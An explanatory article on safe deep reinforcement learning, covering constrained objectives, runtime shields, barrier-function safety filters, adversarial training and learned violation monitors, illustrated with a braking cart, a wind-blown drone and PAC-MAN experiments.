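# Runtime monitoring and adversarial training in safe deep reinforcement learning

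## Unsafe actions and two ways to reduce them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions, so it can work from large inputs such as camera images. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and energy management among the uses of deep reinforcement learning.

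When a reinforcement learning agent controls a robot or a vehicle, some errors break things or hurt people, whereas errors in a video game do little harm. Safe reinforcement learning developed to address this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to earn a high expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. Engineers can check the agent's actions as it runs and block or replace the dangerous ones. They can also train the agent against an adversary so that the agent proposes fewer dangerous actions.

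### The learning loop and a cart

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall 10 m away at 4 m/s, and full braking slows it by 1 m/s every second. The state is the true situation, here the cart's speed and its distance from the wall. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, here the readings of a speedometer and a distance sensor, which may be wrong. The actions are to accelerate, coast or brake. The reward increases with the cart's speed. A separate number, the safety cost, is 1 if the cart hits the wall and 0 otherwise.

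The policy maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022) describes how training improves it. At each timestep the agent observes, acts and collects a reward, and the learning algorithm uses these records to update the policy network. An episode is a run from a starting state to some end condition, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Engineers usually stop updating the network when they deploy it.

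Training is itself dangerous because the agent learns by trying actions. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Hamilton gives the example of a six-legged robot learning to walk. Some of the policies it tries make its legs cross, catch on each other and pull apart. Engineers therefore do most training in simulation, but a policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real machine.

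An action is unsafe if it makes a collision unavoidable. A body moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The cart moves at 4 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 8 m. It is 10 m from the wall, so it can coast for half a second before it must brake. If it coasts until the wall is 7 m away, it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even under full braking. The unsafe action was coasting past the 8 m mark, although the safety cost is incurred only at the collision, seconds later.

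Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe this distinction with two sets in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The admissible set contains every state that breaks no rule. The control invariant safe set is a smaller set inside it that excludes states near the edge from which the agent cannot avoid breaking a rule. Their formula for the inner set is slightly too loose, since it requires only that some action keep the next state admissible, and a cart 7 m from the wall passes that test. Hamilton's dissertation gives the stronger condition in words. It requires that some action keep the system inside the inner set, so the same guarantee holds at every later step.

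Hamilton and colleagues distinguish unrecoverable breaches, such as a crash, from recoverable ones, such as exceeding a speed limit, and argue that a simulation should stop at a crash. When they tried to replicate published studies, they found that some required the ordinary agents to learn to continue after an unrecoverable failure, which made the safe method look better than it was.

### Why a limit on the average lets disasters through

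Maximising expected return does not rule out rare large losses. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger with two policies, whose average returns are 311 and 310 (plus an identical term for later rewards). In the worst case, the first policy's return falls to 44, while the second's remains 310. An algorithm that maximises only average return selects the first policy because its average is one point higher, despite its much lower worst-case return.

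The standard remedy is to keep safety out of the reward and give it a limit of its own. Write J_r for the expected total reward of a policy and J_c for its expected total safety cost. The constrained problem is then

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d,

where d is the limit that the designer allows. A decision problem with such limits attached is a constrained Markov decision process, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. A common way to solve it is to maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d) instead. The algorithm raises λ, a price on safety cost, while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers it when there is slack.

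J_c is also an average, so if the designer of the cart sets d at 0.01, a policy that crashes once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint exactly. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on constraints that are sensitive to rare events, notes that expected-cost limits in general let a policy balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, which is within the limit, although one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Adjusting λ does not help, because the adjustment depends only on the average cost and not on how costs are spread across episodes.

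Tetteh and Fleming also measured how much this happens in practice. They evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. On the PointGoal1 task, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed for this constrained problem, had a mean cost of 19, but the cost averaged 139 in their worst tenth of episodes. They also achieved little of the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, whose mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit.

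Each of these figures comes from one to four training runs, and the pattern does not hold on every task. On the navigation tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried stronger constraints, return collapsed before the worst episodes came under control. On two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept the return. Tetteh and Fleming tentatively suggest that controlling the worst episodes depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

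García and Fernández had already noted that one drawback of constrained methods is that they do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Hamilton adds that a cost limit does not stop the agent from exploring unsafe behaviour while it learns, so such training has to stay in simulation. A designer can instead require the limit to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once may ruin the hardware. They note that such hard limits are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a mechanism outside the policy.

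### A check outside the policy, a change inside it

A monitor is one such mechanism, a separate component that checks states or actions while the agent runs. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others intervene, an arrangement that control engineers call run time assurance. The policy proposes an action, the monitor tests it, and the machine executes either that action or a safer one. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions, usually using a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. A safety filter does the same for continuous controls such as steering or throttle, and changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. If the monitor rejects an action altogether, it may hand control to a fallback policy, a controller designed only to keep the system safe.

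For the cart, the monitor computes the stopping distance, v²/(2b), and compares it with the distance to the wall. It lets the policy coast at 10 m but overrides anything except full braking at 8 m. This check works the same way for a well-trained network and for one that picks actions at random, but it does depend on the numbers in the formula. If the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the cart needs the full 10 m to stop, and it will hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s if the monitor steps in at 8 m.

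Adversarial training changes the policy itself. While the policy learns, an adversary disturbs its situation to make it fail, and the policy learns from the failures. An early paper on this method, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), treated simulator errors as extra forces on the simulated body and trained a second agent to apply those forces where they did the most harm. The designer sets a perturbation budget, often written ε, which is the largest disturbance the adversary may use. The adversary is removed after training, and its effect remains only in the network's weights.

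Suppose the adversary can cut the cart's braking rate by up to half during training. To stop within 10 m, the cart must then be travelling at no more than about 3.2 m/s when it starts to brake, compared with almost 4.5 m/s under full braking. A policy that has learned to allow for weaker brakes approaches more slowly, and a monitor would rarely need to interrupt it. But training only makes a slower approach more likely. Adversarial training adds no component that compares speed with distance once the cart is in use, and the policy has not been trained on floors slippery enough to reduce braking by more than half.

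### What an adversary may disturb

The same four targets recur across the literature, and they matter as much for monitors as for policies because any of them can also go wrong by accident. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of over sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb each part of the loop, either with random noise or with an adversary that picks the most damaging value.

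Attacks on observations are the ones most similar to the well-known attacks on image classifiers. The adversary feeds the policy a false reading within some distance of the true one. Schott and colleagues stress that this leaves the real state unchanged, so it does harm only if it changes the policy's action. For example, if a cart needs 8 m to stop and its sensor reads 10 m when the wall is 7.5 m away, the cart appears to have 2 m to spare but can no longer brake in time.

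An adversary can also tamper with actions before they reach the machine. Schott and colleagues describe a car whose policy chooses one steering angle, but the wheels turn by a slightly different one. If the cart's brake command arrives at half strength, the stopping distance doubles to 16 m.

Disturbances of the dynamics change how the environment responds to an action, but not the action itself. Gu and colleagues vary wind, gravity and mass, and in one example lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. The effect of a disturbance also depends on when it occurs. In a lane-change example, Schott and colleagues have the adversary move the surrounding cars after the policy has chosen its manoeuvre but before the manoeuvre takes effect, so the policy's choice is based on outdated positions. If the adversary moves the cars after the manoeuvre takes effect, the policy observes their new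 positions before it chooses its next action.

Opponents are other agents whose behaviour makes the task harder. The benchmark of Gu and colleagues includes a door-opening task in which a second robot arm obstructs the first. Opponents deserve a separate entry because they can respond to what the policy does, although both works classify them as changes to the environment, which is formally correct. For the cart, an opponent might be a second cart that pulls out 6 m ahead.

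Gu and colleagues add a fifth target, the reward signal. Schott and colleagues exclude it because the agent uses rewards only in training. Gu and colleagues also observe that designers tend to build a robust policy to withstand one type of disturbance. In their tests, existing algorithms often performed poorly on the harder tasks even when only one part of the loop was under attack.

### How surveys have divided the field

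In 2015, García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning methods by what they modify. The first group changes the objective, for instance by maximising the worst-case return, penalising risk or adding constraints. The second keeps the objective but changes exploration, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk to steer the agent away from danger. Neither monitoring nor adversarial training has its own heading. The closest match to a monitor is a teacher, which may be a simple controller, that supplies actions when it judges them necessary. Adversarial training most resembles the robust Markov decision process, in which each action has a set of possible outcome probabilities and the policy must do well under the worst of them.

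Seven years later, Hamilton and colleagues kept both groups, calling them reward shaping and safe exploration, and placed run time assurance within safe exploration. They added a third and newest category, adversarial training or retraining, which is broader than training against a live adversary with a budget. It covers finding unsafe behaviour in an agent, usually one that already performs well, and generating data to correct it.

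Schott and colleagues divide the field differently. They group safety shields and constrained objectives as safe reinforcement learning, and treat adversarial methods as a separate branch of robustness research. Kushwaha and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say robust and safe reinforcement learning share some mathematics, such as optimising for the worst case, but robust methods deal with uncertainty about the world, while safe methods deal with explicit constraints on behaviour.

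These categories overlap. García and Fernández concede that changing the objective also changes exploration, so their second group strictly contains the first. Run time assurance can also operate during training, where it affects the experience the policy learns from. Schott and colleagues classify the detection of tampered observations as an adversarial method, but a detector that inspects inputs at run time and discards suspicious ones would ordinarily be called a monitor. It is more useful to classify methods by whether they change the policy's weights, the action that reaches the machine, or both.

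## Shields and safety filters that replace unsafe actions

Shields and safety filters need no knowledge of the policy, but they need a model of the environment good enough to determine whether an action is unsafe before it takes effect. Engineers usually build shields for problems with finitely many states and actions, such as a robot moving between the cells of a grid.

### Building a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the construction with a delivery drone that flies over a grid. Some cells contain buildings, and wind can push the drone off course.

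The designer first writes the safety rule in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which can describe the order and timing of events. The drone's rule is that it never enters a cell with a building. Software converts the rule into extra states of the model, so that breaking the rule always means entering a state labeled "unsafe". This works for any rule that a finite record of events can prove broken. It doesn't work for "the drone eventually arrives", because no finite flight can disprove that. A shield can only support such a rule indirectly, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery before it arrives.

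The designer then builds a model, a Markov decision process, that lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. The designer includes only the features that matter for safety, leaving out others such as the drone's destination and the air temperature. This can greatly reduce the number of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built a shield for the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² by ignoring which dots remained.

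A model checker, a program that analyses every state of such a model, then computes the risk of each action a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later breach that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of a breach if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

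Suppose the drone is two cells west of a building and can fly only north or east. Each move succeeds with probability 0.95. Otherwise the wind carries the drone north-east. If it flies east, it will probably end up beside the building. Its best move from there is north, with a 0.05 chance that the wind blows it into the wall. If the other nearby cells are safe, the risk of flying east is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.048, and the risk of flying north is zero. A shield with a threshold of 0.03 blocks the move east, and one with a threshold of 0.05 allows it.

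A designer who lacks reliable probabilities, or who wants an absolute guarantee, can treat the environment as an opponent that may pick any outcome in the model. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states as the dangerous set. It then adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one outcome in that set, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the invariant safe set. In the drone example, the cell beside the building is dangerous because the wind could strike whichever way the drone flies, so the shield blocks the move that leads there. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the shield treats rare gusts the same as common breezes.

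### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

A pre-shield removes risky actions before the policy chooses. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the set that remains as

pre(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ},

where δ is the threshold. The policy receives this set as a mask over its actions and picks the one it prefers. The learning algorithm has to accept such a mask. Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning have versions that do.

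After the policy chooses an action, a post-shield passes it to the machine if its risk is at most δ and otherwise substitutes another action. The designer decides how to pick the substitute, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action in that state, or the safe action with the highest value by the policy's own estimates. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm because it doesn't restrict which actions the policy can propose. The drawback is that the designer's function, not the policy, chooses the action after a rejection.

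When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky actions. The machine keeps running, but at a risk above the designer's limit.

### Probabilistic shields

A risk threshold of zero is often impractical. A drone always has some risk of colliding with another aircraft that flies erratically, so a shield that allowed no risk might have to ground it. Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields for such cases. They compared each action with the safest one in the same state, because the agent must act even when every action is risky.

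They describe the shield as one that blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by more than a threshold. Their formula makes this threshold a ratio. The shield allows action a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min risk(s, a′),

where the minimum is over all actions a′ in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of moves.

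With this ratio, if the safest action has zero risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has any risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found this on all their test problems in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, so they also tested a version that limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit instead, as does *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A fixed limit is easier to interpret but can leave a state with no permitted action.

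Probabilistic shields usually look only a limited number of steps ahead. An event with a small chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually, so over an unlimited future nearly every action can look equally bad. Errors in the model also build up as the forecast gets longer. Jansen and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps in PAC-MAN and compared shielded and unshielded agents over 300 training games. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much higher. Ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, so there may be no way out by the time the shield detects the danger.

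### Why a limit on each step does not bound the whole run

If a machine has an independent 0.001 probability of a breach at each step, the probability of at least one breach over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the probability for the whole run below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.00001.

A shield can allow a series of actions that together exceed its risk limit, because it calculates the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two actions, A and B, and a limit of 0.1 on the probability of a breach within four steps. Suppose A is harmless and B has a 0.1 risk of a breach each time it is taken. At every step, the shield calculates that taking B now and A from then on stays within the limit, so it allows B. A policy that takes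 B all four times has a breach probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Jansen and colleagues had already warned that a sequence of bad choices could break the safety rule with high probability.

A shield that assumes the worst about later actions would block every action in many models, even where safe policies exist. The designer can instead limit the total risk permitted over a run. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risks permitted at each step add up to at most ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, as long as the fallback policy meets that limit from the start. For a run with no fixed end, the risk permitted per step must shrink towards zero over time, or the sum would grow without bound.

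Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield can keep the probability of failure over the whole run within a limit without ever interfering with a policy that already respects that limit. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. They prove that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there are models in which no shield can do both.

Their counterexample has five states. The first move leads to one of two states with equal probability. Each offers a harmless action and a harmful one that always ends in failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in just one of the two states fails half the time, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. Suppose the policy proposes the harmful action in one of these states. If the shield blocks it, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy that would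 have taken the harmless action in the other state. If the shield allows it, it has to block the harmful action in the other state, which interferes with an acceptable policy that takes the harmful action only there. Whether the action is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in the state the run did not reach, which the shield has no record of.

Designers therefore have to choose between letting some unsafe policies through and blocking some safe ones. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the run did not go. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always keeps the limit, but in their tests it allowed no more than the zero-risk shield did. Their saturated shields fall between these two. They keep the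 limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the five-state example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only in the first state, and another permits it only in the second.

They prove that saturated shields always exist but give no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approximate one by starting from a zero-risk shield and adding recorded decisions one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield now allows is still within the limit. The shield can grow this way between episodes, but growing it during an episode would break the guarantee, even though each intermediate shield is safe.

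Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated problems with between 15 and about 87,000 states. In one, an agent manages the power of a battery-driven device, and without a shield it failed with probability 0.48. The difference-based shield allowed all of its actions, even with a limit of 0.01. The shield that grew between episodes kept the failure probability to about 0.01 and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, barely more than the 77% that the zero-risk shield allowed. The gain over the zero-risk shield was larger on a drone task with a limit of 0.2. The difference-based shield again changed nothing, and the agent failed with probability 0.24. The growing shield lowered this to about 0.16 and allowed 54% of choices, compared with 21% for the zero-risk shield.

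The older, difference-based shield did better in a few cases. When the drone agent acted at random under the same limit, this shield kept failures to 0.05 and allowed 84% of choices, compared with 72% for the growing shield. But its construction doesn't guarantee such a result, and it failed on the same task with a different agent.

### Safety filters for continuous control

A car's steering angle can take any value in a range, so an engineer cannot list the risk of every action in a table. Filters for such machines start from an invariant safe set. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the machine takes action u in state x. A set C of permitted states is invariant if

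for every x in C, some available action u puts f(x, u) in C.

The next state must lie in C, which is a stricter requirement than breaking no rule. For the cart, C contains every pair of speed v and distance d with d ≥ v²/2. Full braking keeps the cart in this set until it stops.

Random disturbances may make such a guarantee impossible. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version, in which some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set falls to about 37% after 100 periods of N steps.

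The simplest way to use an invariant set is a switch, called a simplex architecture. The monitor predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in C, the action goes ahead; otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the cart's monitor runs ten times a second. At 4 m/s the cart covers 0.4 m between checks. If it is 8.3 m from the wall and the policy proposes to coast, it would be 7.9 m away at the next check, outside the set, so the monitor has to apply the brakes now. In the explicit version, the engineer computes C in advance. The implicit version simulates the fallback policy from the predicted state and checks that the path stays safe, which avoids computing C but requires more computation at each step. Hamilton and colleagues tested both versions.

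A simplex switch goes from no intervention to full intervention at once. A barrier filter intervenes by degrees. The engineer chooses a function h(x), called a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, showed how to build such functions into a controller that solves a small optimisation problem as it runs. In the form that Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, describe for reinforcement learning, the filter finds the action u that solves

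min ‖u − u_proposed‖ subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh for some positive number γ. The safety margin can then shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge of the set. Guerrier and colleagues point out that forbidding any decrease in h would also be safe, but the machine could then never approach the edge and might be unable to do its job.

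For the cart, let h = d − v²/2 be the distance to spare after a full stop, and let u be the braking rate, which can be at most 1. The distance shrinks at rate v and braking lowers the speed at rate u, so ḣ = −v(1 − u). The constraint becomes

u ≥ 1 − γh/v.

With γ = 1 and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter lets the cart coast at 12 m but requires half braking at 10 m and full braking at 8 m. The simplex switch would not have intervened at 10 m. With γ = 2, the filter also allows coasting at 10 m, then increases the required braking faster. A larger γ therefore gives the policy more freedom but makes the filter intervene more abruptly.

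If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle in real time. Choosing h is harder. If h is simply the distance to the wall, its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u. No braking force can change that rate at the present instant, so the filter cannot use the constraint to choose an action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a case of this kind in which the filter cannot enforce the constraint even with unlimited actuator force, and refers to higher-order barrier functions as the remedy.

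A barrier filter is a projection filter, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest action in a safe set. Engineers can define that set with a barrier function or by computing every state the machine could reach. Either way, they tend to use a smaller set than necessary. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that, for continuous systems in general, no algorithm can always compute a filter that blocks only the actions it must. They give the example of linear barrier functions, which are easy to compute but have to be overly conservative to be safe.

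### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees are about the model, so they apply to the real machine only if the model is correct. If the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Treating the environment as an opponent removes the need for correct probabilities, but the model must still include every possible outcome. In PAC-MAN, Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from recorded games, so the accuracy of their risk figures depends on those estimates. Some designs allow for a range of possible models, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Others replace part of the model with a learned estimate. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025), for instance, depends on the accuracy of a learned safety critic.

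A shield also depends on correctly identifying the machine's current state. A shield that keeps a drone out of every cell the model labels as a building still relies on the camera to recognise buildings. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires the user to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. A mistake in that function makes the shield unreliable even if the model and the risk calculation are perfect. Designers can build shields for agents that receive only partial information, but these shields must block any action that might be unsafe in at least one of the states the agent could be in, and they are much harder to compute.

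A shield enforces only the rules its designer wrote. A shield that stops a cart from hitting walls may still let it run over someone's foot. Writing complete rules takes work even in simple settings. Giacobbe and others wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games, according to a 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues.

Finally, a safe action has to exist. Invariance ensures this if the machine starts inside the set and its actuators deliver what the model assumes. If the cart's brakes drop to half strength when it is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the constraint still requires u ≥ 1 but the cart can reach only 0.5, so the optimisation problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety constraints and actuator limits. For systems with linear dynamics,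 it gives tests that certify in advance the region where a solution exists. Outside that region, an engineer still needs a fallback, which the barrier guarantee does not cover.

### Experiments on small grids

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields on two maps in an extended version of MiniGrid, a popular set of simulated worlds in which an agent moves between the tiles of a grid. On the first map, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. It had a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents without a shield and with shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and averaged five runs of each.

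Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with few falls into the lava. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell throughout training, even though the penalty for a fall was as large as the reward for a success. The shielded agents' few falls are consistent with shield thresholds above zero.

On the second map, another agent patrolled the grid, and the learner had to reach the goal without being caught. The patrol followed a fixed route, but the shield treated every move available to the patrol as possible and used a threshold of zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the patrol. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the patrol, and the number of catches rose steadily.

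These conditions suited shielding unusually well. The software generated the shield's model directly from the code of the simulated world, so the model was exact and no translation function was needed. Pranger and Könighofer report only training curves on two small maps and do not compare the shields with any other safety method. The unshielded agent's failure on the second map may not be typical. In a similar test in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with a second drone that tried to cause collisions, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid them and earned about the same reward as the shielded agent. The shielded agent reached that reward in a fraction of the time and never collided.

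The same article describes a test of different thresholds in which a drone had to fly past buildings. Wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than it did without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned less reward in the end. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with the two shields that allowed some risk than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

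### What shielding costs

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists three drawbacks of shields: dependence on a model, possible harm to learning, and the computation required. Depending on a model is a drawback partly because someone who understands the environment has to describe it in a formal modelling language, and Pranger and Könighofer say that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack the training to do this. Their software automates this step for MiniGrid worlds, but not for a real robot. A shield may harm learning because keeping an agent out of dangerous states also keeps it from gathering experience there.

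Computation limits the size of the problems that shields can handle. According to the article, the best methods can handle models with billions of states, but realistic environments may need far more. For the largest PAC-MAN maze, Jansen and colleagues ran about 270,000 separate model checks, which took five and a half hours on a single processor thread. They had to do this only once, before training, and looking up a stored risk afterwards is fast. Heck and colleagues' shields need more computation while the agent runs because they track its past decisions, but even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second.

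When the table of risks would be too large to compute or store, a shield can calculate the risks of the next few decisions while the machine carries out the current one. Könighofer and colleagues note in the 2022 survey that this method has no upper limit on its computing time. It therefore suits machines that can safely stop and wait for an answer, as warehouse robots usually can, but not aircraft in flight.

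## Learned monitors that predict a violation

For some machines, nobody can write the model that a shield requires. A robot arm that pulls blocks out of a wooden tower works from camera images, and engineers have no usable equations for how a leaning tower changes those images. They can record many runs, label the ones in which something went wrong, and train a monitor on the recordings. Such a monitor lacks the proof that supports a shield. Its accuracy depends on how closely the recordings resemble the conditions in which the machine later operates, so engineers have to measure it by experiment.

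### SMARLA: predicting a violation from Q-values

An agent that chooses among a few actions often learns a Q-value for each one, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action in the current state. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that reads only these Q-values and raises an alarm when a violation looks likely. Because it doesn't need the policy's weights, training data or camera images, the same design fits agents with very different inputs. It only works for agents that have a finite list of actions and always pick the same action in the same state.

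SMARLA first groups states with similar Q-values. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. Suppose d is 0.2 and the Q-values in one state are 0.63 for coasting and 0.41 for braking. Dividing by 0.2 and rounding up gives 4 and 3. A state with values of 0.78 and 0.55 also gives 4 and 3, so it joins the same group. If d is too large, safe and dangerous states end up together. If it is too small, each group has too few examples to learn from. In a driving test, a d of 0.2 reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.

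The monitor then describes a run as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every group the run has visited so far, and discards the order of the visits. A random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the data, uses the row to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, of which 6% to 13% contained a violation.

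The estimate changes at every step, so the designer needs a rule for when to warn. SMARLA computes an interval around the forest's average estimate p̄,

p̄ ± 1.96 · σ/√m,

where m is the number of trees and σ is the spread of their estimates. It can warn when the upper end of this interval reaches 50%, when the average does, or when the lower end does. The upper end gives the earliest warnings and the most false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat the interval as a 95% range for the probability of a violation, which is too generous. It becomes narrower as the designer adds trees, even if the forest has learned nothing new, so it shows only how closely the trees agree on average.

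### How often SMARLA was right, and how early

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a violation occurs if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb the right-hand hill without crossing the left edge of the map. In the third task, a car must avoid hitting other vehicles while driving on a three-lane highway for up to 30 steps. Each test used 1,000 runs, and the results below are for the earliest warning rule.

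| Task | Violations | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 |

The highway result is much weaker than the other two. The monitor missed about a third of the collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and some correct warnings came only one step before the crash. The reported precision is still above 96% because it is an average over safe and unsafe runs, weighted by how common each is, and 94% of the runs were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also have been right in 94% of runs.

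Changing the warning rule didn't solve the problem. Waiting for the lower end of the interval removed all 11 false alarms in Cart-Pole and still gave 83 steps of warning on average, but on the highway it only cut false alarms from 46 to 38. Counting how often a run visited each group, rather than just whether it did, improved predictions late in a drive but raised false alarms under the earliest rule from 46 to 67.

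Violations may have been easier to predict in these tests than they would be elsewhere. In all three tasks, a violation also reduced the agent's reward, either through a penalty or by ending the run early, so the Q-values contained information about danger. If the designer leaves safety out of the reward, as in a constrained problem, Q-values may reveal little about it. The test runs also came from the same agent and simulator as the training runs. SMARLA ignored states in groups that were absent from the forest's training data, although Zolfagharian and colleagues mention that stopping the agent would be more cautious.

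Every run continued after the alarm, so the tests measured how much time a warning leaves, not whether any response would have prevented the violation. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), pairs the monitor with a pre-deployment search for failing runs, because neither testing nor monitoring is enough alone.

### Safety critics

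SMARLA estimates the danger of a whole run, which doesn't tell the agent which action to avoid. A safety critic estimates the danger of each action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to predict the probability of a future failure. Let c(s) be 1 if state s breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate Q_c should satisfy the Bellman equation

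Q_c(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q_c(s′, a′)].

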